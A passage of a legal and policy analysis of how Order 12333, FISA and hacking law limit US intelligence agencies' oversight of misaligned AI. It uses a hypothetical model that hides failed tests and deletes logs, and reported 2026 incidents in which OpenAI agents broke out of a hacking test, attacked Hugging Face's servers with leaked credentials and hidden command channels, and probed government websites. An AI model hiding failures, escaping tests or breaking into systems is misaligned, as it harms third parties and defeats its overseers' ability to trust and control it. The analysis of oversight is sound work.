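I think Feldman is right about searching in many cases, but less so about retention. The five-year limit he relies on applies to information an agency has not evaluated. An agency could avoid much of the deletion problem by training only on documents it has evaluated and may keep permanently, although reading a million documents would be slow. The guidance also applies the rules on retention and sharing "where applicable", which gives lawyers some room to treat a model differently from stored files. Feldman considers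 this reading but doubts that a cautious lawyer would rely on it.

Exempting all model weights would create the opposite problem. An agency that had held a set of files for four years and eleven months could train a model on them, delete them on time and keep whatever the model had memorised. Feldman's narrower exemption would prevent this only if someone outside the project checked the evidence that the model had not memorised anything.

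### Who can look inside an agency

The engineer will probably never know how the NSA handled her name, so she has to rely on others to check. Some of them can examine anything an intelligence agency does, but the FISA Court can examine only what FISA covers, so it would have no role in reviewing the Heron transcript.

| Check | Activity under Order 12333 | Activity under FISA |
|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers and privacy officers | Yes | Yes |
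| Inspectors general | Yes | Yes |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes |
| FISA Court | No | Yes |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Mainly counterterrorism | Mainly counterterrorism |
| Ordinary courts | Rarely | Sometimes, mostly in criminal cases |

**Agency lawyers** see the most. They approve operations in advance, and Executive Order 12333 requires agency heads to tell a board of presidential advisers about activities that may be unlawful. But the lawyers work for the agency whose plans they review, and outsiders rarely see their advice.

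**Inspectors general** investigate their own agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Chuck Grassley of 12 cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American. The NSA discovered this through an audit within days, but it learned of several of the other cases only because the employees confessed.

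Inspectors general are not fully independent. The Attorney General, the Secretary of Defense and the CIA's director can each stop certain inquiries to protect national security, but they have to tell Congress. In January 2025, President Trump fired the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

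The National Security Act requires the President to keep the **House and Senate intelligence committees** "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees can hold secret hearings, issue subpoenas and propose cutting a programme's funding. But they cannot order an agency to stop an operation, and their members may struggle to explain a problem to voters when the facts are classified.

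They also depend on the executive branch to cooperate. On 1 May 2026 the Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate committee asked for the release of a FISA Court ruling that criticised the agencies. Senator Ron Wyden's office said in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that the administration did not respond.

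**The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board** is an independent agency with five seats. It has access to classified programmes and can publish what it finds, which is unusual. In 2022 the government released part of the board staff's review of a CIA programme that collected data in bulk under Order 12333. CIA analysts who searched the data for Americans saw a pop-up reminder that they needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but they did not have to record it.

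That review concerned terrorism, which is the board's main subject. The district court's *Memorandum Opinion* in a case about the board describes the board's job as reviewing the government's counterterrorism work and the related laws and policies. The board would have a weak claim to examine the Heron transcript because it doesn't involve terrorists.

The board also had only one member left by April 2026, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in Trump's first administration. Trump had fired its three Democrats in January 2025. PCLOB's *Board Members* page still listed Williams in May. The board needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Its staff can still publish reports under rules the full board adopted in October 2024.

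Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, and the case was before the federal appeals court in Washington in November 2026. Their lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the President's office and deleted a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). A ruling for the government could also affect other agencies (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

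### The FBI's searches

The best-documented failures concern Section 702. The messages collected from foreign targets include some exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can search part of this collection for an American's name without a warrant. It is supposed to do so only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, in limited circumstances, evidence of a crime.

A FISA Court opinion of April 2022 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Most press accounts dated them to 2020 and early 2021, though some said they spanned several years. The FBI had searched for information about 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, and about more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The campaign had allegedly been a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms were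 connected closely enough to foreign activity to justify the search.

Justice Department lawyers found these errors by auditing samples of the FBI's searches, which the FBI had run without a judge seeing them first. The lawyers reported the errors to the court, and the public learned of them when the government released the opinion in May 2023.

The FBI changed its systems and training, and in 2024 Congress wrote tighter approval and record-keeping rules into law. FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5% complied with the rules, according to a report by the oversight board's staff (summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, 2026). The staff also worried that the new rules might be discouraging agents from making proper searches.

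Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that "per the FISA Court itself" the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant, according to *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire. Two official figures are slightly lower. A government fact sheet in March 2026 gave 98.9%, and the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

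The small differences between these figures hardly matter. If 1.5% of 7,400 searches broke the rules, that would be about 110 a year, far fewer than the earlier 278,000. It matters more whether the FBI was counting all its searches.

The FBI had a tool called the participants filter. Suppose an agent searches for the recruiter who offered an engineer $5,000, and gets 3,000 of his messages. A menu lists everyone he wrote to. The agent picks the engineer and sees only his messages with her. The FBI treated this as sorting the results of a search it had already logged, although it gave the agent much the same result as searching for the engineer by name.

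In February 2025 the Justice Department told the FISA Court that the filter had run searches the FBI had not properly counted, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED. The FBI switched the filter off in March and later brought it back with changes. The oversight board's staff reported that the FBI now records each use of the filter as a separate search.

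On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court ruled on filters more broadly. The ruling is secret, but press reports say the court found that narrowing results to one American's messages counts as a search of that person, and ordered the government to rebuild the filtering tools. The Brennan Center, citing The New York Times and The Washington Post, says the FBI had been using another filter like the first, and the NSA and the CIA used similar tools. The court still renewed its approval of the programme.

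If the reports are right, the recent statistics cannot show how well the agencies have followed the rules. The yearly totals left out the filtered searches, and the auditors who calculated the compliance rates could not have checked searches that nobody had recorded as searches. Some of these searches may have been entirely justified, but nobody outside the government knows how many there were or how many had a proper reason.

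IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reported that the inspector general's October 2025 review found the FBI's internal auditing office understaffed and merging with another division. The inspector general could not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

The government had until 13 September to declassify the March ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told senators that he expected to meet the deadline. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained that the ruling was still secret and demanded an explanation by 6 November. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, but an appeal would not obviously excuse the government from publishing a summary.

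Wyden has also warned about a different secret, a legal interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. He says it directly affects Americans' privacy, but he cannot legally explain how. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) found that some reporters had confused the two secrets.

### Taking an agency to court

An American who suspects that an agency has misused her information can sue, but she first has to show that the agency has harmed her, a requirement called standing. This is hard to do when the surveillance is secret.

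In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to be watching, and some had started flying to meetings to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. To have standing, they had to show that the harm they feared was "certainly impending". The Court said they were only guessing that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get the FISA Court's approval, succeed in collecting the contacts' communications, and pick up their own conversations. It also said they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

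In response to the worry that nobody could ever challenge the law, the Court said two groups could. A company can object to a directive it receives. A defendant can also object, because FISA requires the government to give notice when it uses evidence from surveillance in a trial. But it emerged soon afterwards that the Justice Department had not been telling defendants when evidence came from Section 702, so they had been unable to bring these challenges.

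Agron Hasbajrami was one of them. The FBI arrested him at a New York airport in 2011 for trying to support a terrorist group, and he pleaded guilty. He was already in prison when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Section 702 data without a warrant (Common Dreams, *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*). But she let the evidence stand because the agents had relied on the law in good faith. Her ruling does not bind other courts, so it does not force the FBI to get warrants elsewhere.

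Surveillance under Order 12333 is even harder to challenge. The company receives no directive, FISA's notice rule does not apply, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Even a plaintiff with good evidence may lose because the government can ask a judge to exclude state secrets. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, spent years challenging the NSA's collection from internet cables under Section 702, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 on state secrets grounds.

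Unlike most of these plaintiffs, the engineer in the Heron transcript could find out that her information was shared, because the developer knows it sent her name to the NSA and could tell her. She might then use the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets citizens and permanent residents sue over some misuse of federal records about them. But the Act mainly covers files that an agency looks up by a person's name, so the NSA could reply that it had filed the transcript under "Heron" instead. Intelligence agencies can also exempt many of their files from parts of the Act.

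## Whether the limits block oversight of misalignment

Suppose the developer of Heron discovers that the model has been hiding failed tests from the engineers who run them. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody outside the company has tampered with it. The NSA wants to know how often this happens and whether a more capable version might do something worse on a power company's network.

### The case that the agencies must stay out

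Heron is an American company's property, not a foreign government, organisation or person, so information about its behaviour is not foreign intelligence. Some of Heron's users are foreign, but that makes only information about their own activities foreign intelligence, and the hidden tests are unrelated to those users.

Heron's behaviour is not a counterintelligence matter either. *Executive Order 12333* limits counterintelligence to dealing with spying, sabotage and similar acts "conducted for or on behalf of" foreigners or international terrorists. A model that wrecks a database can do as much harm as a saboteur, but it falls outside this definition because it isn't acting on anyone's behalf.

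Without one of these purposes, the NSA and the CIA have no mission to study Heron on their own initiative. They may not collect foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about a US person's domestic activities, and a training run in California is a domestic activity, so they could not justify the work as foreign intelligence. The CIA would also risk performing an internal security function.

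FISA doesn't help because it requires a foreign target, and there isn't one. An individual order requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and Section 702 requires the target to be a foreigner abroad. FISA's definition of a "person" includes entities as well as individuals, so it might be stretched to cover Heron, but Heron still wouldn't be foreign. Section 2.5 of Order 12333 also requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

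This argument holds for the NSA or the CIA studying Heron secretly or against the developer's wishes. It is weaker for the offices that may collect only openly, such as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Section 1.7 lets these offices collect "information, intelligence, and counterintelligence", and the order neither defines "information" nor limits it to foreign subjects. Read literally, this lets the Director's staff ask the developer about the hidden tests. A lawyer who reads the order more strictly would reply that section 1.1 describes the whole intelligence effort as protection from "foreign security threats". Under either reading, the developer could decline to answer.

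Section 2.3 also lets agencies keep and share information needed to protect people's safety, without requiring a foreign connection. If the NSA already had a transcript in which Heron planned to attack a hospital's network, it could use this category to pass on a warning, though the category does not give the NSA a new mission.

### Testing by consent, and what the benchmark measures

The developer can invite the NSA to study Heron, but the agency still needs a task that covers the work. Executive Order 14409 assigns it one, but only for "advanced cyber capabilities". The classified benchmark therefore measures how well a model can hack. Misalignment concerns what a model does without being asked, and a model can be very good at hacking but never hack unless asked.

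Two models could each solve 40 of 50 hacking tasks in different ways. One might attack only the computers it has permission to attack, while the other breaks into the computer that grades the test and copies the answers. If officials record only the number of solved tasks, they will not see this difference.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that the agents were trying to work out how to get past the test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

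This gives the NSA a good reason to look for cheating as part of its cyber work. A model that steals answers may score higher than its ability at the tested tasks warrants, though stealing them also takes some skill. To detect cheating, officials would have to examine records of how the model reached each answer, and those records could also reveal misalignment. It is not publicly known whether officials do this.

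A clean record would prove much less, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the test may not include the situations that cause trouble. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but had no internet access. It kept looking for a way to finish and tried to break into Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. A benchmark made up of solvable hacking problems might never provoke this behaviour.

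The access scheme also has a gap, because the government's 30-day period depends on a planned release to trusted partners. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the period would never have begun. OpenAI could still have volunteered the model for assessment.

For a broader study of misalignment, the developer could go to the Commerce Department's centre, which Order 12333 does not restrict. The NSA could lend the centre experts under section 2.6, but the Commerce Department would have to run the study. Otherwise, the NSA would be using the loan to take on a mission it does not have.

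### Foreign developers and foreign tampering

The agencies have much more freedom if the misaligned model is foreign. Suppose an AI agent built by a private laboratory in Beijing escapes during testing and gets into a hospital network in Ohio. The laboratory's work is the activity of a foreign organisation, so information about the escape is foreign intelligence even if the laboratory did not intend it. The CIA could try to recruit someone at the laboratory, and the NSA could intercept the laboratory's communications abroad. Section 702 might be less useful, because a private laboratory does not obviously fit any of the topics the FISA Court is publicly known to have approved.

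The agencies' findings might help American developers, for example if they found that a particular training method had made the agent more likely to escape. But the agencies could not investigate a similar accident at a San Francisco laboratory in the same way, so they might know more about loss of control in China than in the United States.

A foreign government may also have information about an American model. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked the national healthcare database, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. Australian officials could offer the NSA what they had learned about the agent, and the NSA could consider whether its procedures allowed it to keep the information. But the NSA could not ask the Australians to spy on OpenAI, because section 2.12 bars agencies from asking others to do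 what the order forbids.

Theft or tampering by a foreign service creates a foreign connection even when the model is American. If a foreign service steals Heron's weights, information about how it uses them, including any failure to control the model, is foreign intelligence. If the service corrupts Heron's training data at the developer's data centre, that is sabotage. The FBI would lead the domestic investigation, and the developer could invite the NSA to examine the model for changes.

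That examination would probably also turn up ordinary flaws, because an analyst looking for a hidden instruction has to test how the model behaves in many situations. The NSA could tell the developer about these flaws. But the search for sabotage would not justify permanently testing every new version of Heron after the agency had found the corrupted data or ruled it out.

### Models on national security systems

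The NSA does not need a foreign connection to protect the government's most sensitive computers. Section 1.7 makes its director the National Manager for National Security Systems. By statute, these include systems that handle classified information, intelligence work, military command or weapons, whether an agency or its contractor runs them.

If Heron worked on a military command network and started deleting log entries to hide its mistakes, the NSA could treat the deletions as a security problem whatever their cause. Order 14409 gave the committee that sets policy for these systems 30 days to prioritise their cyber defence. For AI models, that defence should mean watching what a model does with its access as well as keeping intruders out.

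This role covers the system, though, not the model, so it does not extend to the developer's laboratory just because the government uses a copy of Heron. To find out whether the deletions began in training, the NSA would have to ask the developer or rely on its contract. The agency might also struggle to warn other customers, since the evidence would come from a classified network. Heron might also behave differently there than it does for other customers, because the military had given it different tools and instructions.

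### Whose intent the hacking law requires

The FBI can investigate crimes that have no foreign connection, and a model breaking into someone's computer looks like a crime. The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A model cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors have to show that a person or a company had the intent.

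Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed lawyers about whether the law could apply to the company even though an AI agent carried out the attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not bring a charge under the current law.

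Ohm's substitution supplies an element of the crime that is missing from the actual case. A company is generally guilty of a crime through what its employees do and know at work, and an agent is not an employee. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew at the time of the break-in why the access was not allowed. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

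Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known they might, but after three or four incidents no company can. Developers do now know about the danger, but knowing that an agent might break into some computer is closer to recklessness than to intent. A carmaker similarly knows that some of its cars will crash without intending any particular crash.

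Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable for recklessness under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it turned off a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to a network. However, recklessness in that offence applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Victims can also sue under the Act, but they have to show that the defendant violated it, so the intent requirement applies to them too.

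A prosecutor would have a much better case against an engineer who watched an agent log in with a stranger's password and let it continue, so investigators would need to establish what people at OpenAI saw. OpenAI's account describes several events they could examine. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious scanning of the research network to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI paused its cyber tests after agents took over Artifactory in early July, but restarted them on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

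These facts suggest that OpenAI missed warnings, but they do not show that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

But the FBI does not need proof of intent to investigate. A report of a break-in is enough to open a preliminary investigation, which would include finding out who knew about it. Agents could use subpoenas and warrants to get training logs and staff messages that the NSA could see only if the company volunteered them. The FBI is therefore the agency best placed to reconstruct a misaligned model's behaviour after it has broken into something.

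It is poorly placed to do much else about misalignment. A criminal investigation concerns a past event, and agents lose their grounds for demanding more records once it becomes clear that nobody committed a crime. Grand jury secrecy rules could also stop them from warning another developer about a flaw they had found. Heron's hidden test failures, which have not harmed any outsider's computer, would probably not justify an investigation.

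### What section 4 adds

Section 4 of the White House order on AI directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data unlawfully and then commit a crime with that data.

The executive order makes it more likely that the Justice Department will spend time on such cases, but it creates no new offence. Its wording fits a criminal who sends an AI agent to rob a bank much better than a developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a system during a test, because "utilizes AI to" implies that the person intended the break-in. Even if the President had meant to include accidents, he could not remove the intent requirement from a statute by executive order.

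### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents used leaked passwords and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on 41 of its servers. They took credentials for its private network and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but said it did not know which model was responsible, according to Cyber Daily. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour in its research network. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and an OpenAI computer's name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

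The table shows what the agencies could lawfully have done, which is a separate matter from what they did.

| Stage | FBI | NSA | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unknown, until 20 July | Investigate both a crime and a possible foreign intrusion; demand account records; get warrants | Look for signs of the attack in foreign hackers' communications; lend the FBI experts | Ask sources abroad whether a foreign service was responsible |
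| Traced to OpenAI, from 20 July | Check OpenAI's account, including whether an employee or outsider had directed the agents | End its own collection unless evidence still pointed abroad; keep lending experts | End its collection unless evidence still pointed abroad |
| Afterwards | Continue while a crime or foreign threat remained possible | Study material OpenAI volunteered, if it fitted an assigned task; watch for foreign hackers copying the methods | Find out whether foreign services were copying the methods |

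In the first stage, a foreign attack was a reasonable theory, because a foreign intelligence service might have done what the agents did. They set up a hidden channel for sending commands to the captured servers, which checked for new ones every five seconds. They also encrypted a stolen file and split it into five parts before moving it.

The FBI's first leads could easily have misled it. The AI agents stored stolen credentials and attack tools in an account on another company's platform that belonged to a bystander whose login details had leaked. A subpoena for the owner's name would have produced the wrong suspect. If the attack had still been under way, the computer trespasser rule in federal wiretap law would have let investigators monitor the intruder's traffic with Hugging Face's permission. But the rule defines a trespasser as "a person", so it may not cover an intruder that no person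 is directing.

After 20 July, the FBI did not have to accept OpenAI's account of what had happened. A foreign hacker inside OpenAI's network, or an employee working for one, could have directed the agents to attack Hugging Face and let the company attribute the attack to a test. The FBI could reasonably have spent some weeks ruling this out. The NSA and the CIA had less reason to continue, because the only identified attacker was now an American company's software.

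Much less is known about what the agencies did. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Sources told Reuters that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed its agents' role, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear how far the FBI investigated or whether it asked the NSA or the CIA for help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice.

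State officials have been more open about their work. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and accused it of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (SGGP, 2026), a Vietnamese summary of NBC's reporting. If that is right, state investigators learned of more than 50 unpublicized incidents without any intelligence powers.

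Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general confirmed a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over agents that had allegedly entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026). Arizona will also have to address intent, but under its own criminal law.

### The probes of government websites

OpenAI's agents also used several federal websites in ways the company had not intended. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CNN reported that they had reached the Census data with login details they found online. Transluce, an AI research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's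 Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

These incidents did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign that its agents had obtained nonpublic SEC information, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed came from routine research tasks, in which models often use government websites for reliable facts.

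An attack on the government does not automatically bring in the intelligence agencies, because the attacker may not be foreign. The NSA's role in protecting national security systems also doesn't cover public websites for statistics and company filings. Order 14409 assigns the defense of civilian federal systems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is not an intelligence agency. That agency can borrow NSA experts under section 2.6.

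As a victim, the government can give the FBI its own website logs without asking a company. Those logs would show what the agents did but not why, so investigators would still need OpenAI's records.

Proving a crime might be harder than in the Hugging Face case. Transluce said agents sometimes violated websites' usage policies, but that is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself because the Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Using someone else's login is more serious, but prosecutors would still have to show that a person intended it.

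Transluce also found similar activity against other targets, including the Justice Department and state governments, and could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. The source of that unattributed activity is still unresolved, as the source of the Hugging Face attack was before 20 July. The FBI could reasonably investigate whether a foreign attacker was responsible for it, but would have little reason to do so for the SEC searches that OpenAI has acknowledged.

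### When misalignment looks like sabotage

Supporters of a larger role for the agencies could argue that the law already allows it. A model that hides its mistakes may have an accidental flaw, or a foreign service may have corrupted its training data. Nobody can tell which without investigating, so the agencies would often have a counterintelligence reason to do so.

This is partly true. Hugging Face went several days without knowing who had attacked it. Even OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" for hard tasks, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

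But the uncertainty doesn't always last. An independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents were probing Hugging Face as early as May. A security expert who reviewed his findings said the behaviour matched the agents "to a tee", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. As investigators learn how particular agents behave, it will be harder to claim that any strange attack might be the work of a foreign government.

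The argument is strongest for the FBI, which can open an assessment without any particular facts. Its director, Kash Patel, has called protecting American work on superintelligence one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to ČT24's *Zaměstnance OpenAI obvinili z pokusu odposlouchávat vedení*, a Czech report on the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan. But an assessment would not let the FBI demand Heron's training records. The FBI would need at least an allegation of a crime or a foreign threat to do that.

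The NSA and the CIA are a greater worry because Order 12333 sets no standard of proof for counterintelligence, and its ban on domestic activities may not apply to such work. An agency that wanted to study an American model for other reasons would therefore have an incentive to call the work counterintelligence. The FBI, as coordinator, could object, but it might also want the results.

Suspicion that a foreign service sabotaged a model could last even longer than the suspicion behind Operation CHAOS, that foreigners were running the peace movement. The CIA could have accepted after several studies that they were not, but nobody can examine billions of weights and prove that no foreign service ever influenced them. If the mere possibility of sabotage were enough to justify an investigation, the agencies could investigate every American model indefinitely.

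They should therefore need a fact that suggests foreign involvement. Heron's hidden test failures don't, because models can learn to cheat without anyone's help. An unexplained change to its training data, made at night through an engineer's account from a foreign IP address, would be a good reason to call the FBI. If the engineer had simply been working late while on holiday abroad, the counterintelligence case would end, but the developer would still have to find out why Heron was hiding its failures.

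## Ways to give the agencies a lawful role in misalignment oversight

Heron's developer may want outside help to find out why the model hides its failed tests, and some of the people who could help work for the NSA. There are at least five lawful ways to involve them, which differ mainly in how much the NSA would learn about the company and who could stop the agency.

### What the agencies would bring

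The case for involving the agencies is mostly practical. Their staff already hold security clearances, so they can compare a model's odd behaviour with secret reports on how foreign services tamper with software. The agencies also have guarded buildings and classified computers, where a copy of Heron's weights would be harder to steal. NSA analysts know how intruders hide in a network, which is useful when an AI agent has broken out of a test. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, would need years and a much bigger budget to build the same staff, facilities and expertise.

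These advantages matter most when a model is hacking or someone may have tampered with it, and less for Heron's hidden test failures, which a machine learning researcher could study without a clearance.

One argument against giving the agencies an oversight role is secrecy. If the NSA found a flaw in Heron and classified the finding, hospitals using the model might never hear about it.

The other is that the agencies' main work may give them a reason to keep flaws secret. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and it reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years. Someone then leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in 2017 attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The government now has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but officials designed it for faults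 in software and hardware, not for a model's tendency to cheat.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What an intelligence agency could see | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend experts to a civilian body | Section 2.6 of Order 12333 | Its staff see what they need for the work; the agency gets only what the civilian body shares | The agency's general counsel, the civilian body or the developer |
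| Widen the voluntary tests | A new presidential order and the developer's consent | The model and records the developer agrees to share | The developer or the President |
| Let the Director of National Intelligence coordinate | The President's announcement and a charter | What companies volunteer and what other agencies may lawfully share | The President, or Congress by statute |
| Change Order 12333 | The President's authority over the executive branch | Possibly a company's domestic work, without its consent | A later President, Congress or, rarely, a court |
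| Pass an Act of Congress | The new statute | The findings the Act lets a regulator share | Congress, or a court if the regulator exceeds its powers |

### Lending experts to a civilian body

Section 2.6 of *Executive Order 12333* lets an intelligence agency provide equipment, technical knowledge or expert staff "for use by any department or agency". The recipient does not have to be a police force, and the work does not need a foreign connection.

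Suppose CAISSI agrees with Heron's developer to study the hidden failures, but has nobody who can interpret the model's network logs. It asks the NSA for two analysts for three months. The NSA's general counsel must approve the loan, because section 2.6 requires approval "in each case" when an agency lends experts. The section does not require this approval for equipment or technical knowledge, so it would let the NSA lend a secure computer without the general counsel's approval.

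The order does not define a "case". A strict general counsel would approve two named analysts for one study, while a more relaxed one might treat a year of model testing as a single case. The general counsel also works for the agency lending the staff, and their role is only to judge whether the loan is lawful.

Once the analysts arrive, the rules that apply depend on whom they are working for. The order counts anyone "acting for" an intelligence agency as its employee. Analysts who take instructions only from CAISSI are helping a civilian study. But if one of them sends her NSA manager a private note on how Heron picks its targets, she is collecting information for the NSA again, and the NSA needs its own legal grounds to have it.

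The main objection is that borrowed analysts cannot forget what they have seen. A written agreement could reduce the problem by requiring them to use only CAISSI's computers, forbidding them to report back to the NSA, and keeping them off the agency's own hacking work with Heron for a year. Section 2.6 requires none of this, so CAISSI and the developer would have to insist on it. They should also watch how many analysts CAISSI borrows. Two are helpful, but if most of its testers came from the NSA, CAISSI would no longer be a civilian body in practice.

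Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, suggests putting more distance between the agencies and the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that the leading AI companies will form a body to regulate themselves. He wants a national laboratory such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre, to tell this body what the national security agencies think it should measure. A civil society group would do the same for harms to the public. His proposal is about setting priorities, but a laboratory could also host the tests, since it would have cleared staff and secure rooms. Sandia also works for the intelligence agencies, though, so its independence would depend on the contract.

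### Widening the voluntary tests

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a part in testing models for hacking ability. The President could issue another order that adds testing for misalignment, and the developer's consent would still provide the legal basis for access. Intelligence agencies might welcome the work, since Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* relayed a Washington Post report that they had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models.

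The new order would have to do more than add misalignment to the list of tests. The government's 30 days depend on a planned release, so the order would have to invite developers to bring in models much earlier, including ones they intend to keep for internal use. It would also have to cover groups of models because, as De Mooy points out, important capabilities increasingly emerge when models interact. A test of one copy of Heron might not reveal what several hundred copies would do together.

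The NSA would see more of the company than it does now. Officials need the model and a network to test whether Heron can break in. To find out why it hides failures, they may need training records, earlier versions of the model and the engineers' notes on what they rewarded it for. A developer could agree to the hacking tests but refuse to share this material, which includes some of its most valuable secrets.

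Critics would object that the present framework is already secret, so a wider one would hide even more. The test questions should stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train Heron to pass without improving its behavior outside the test. That reason doesn't apply to the results. De Mooy, who accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. She also wants developers to get written reasons and a right of appeal to a different authority.

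The President could also divide the work without giving the NSA a new mission. The NSA would keep testing models for hacking ability, and CAISSI would test for misalignment, borrowing NSA analysts when it needed them.

The companies have agreed to do some of the checking themselves. On 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord met officials and set dates for carrying it out. By the end of the month each is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, CNA reported. They are also to announce a process for monitoring alignment, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor might find Heron's hidden failures without any official seeing the training records. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and no law stops it from leaving the accord.

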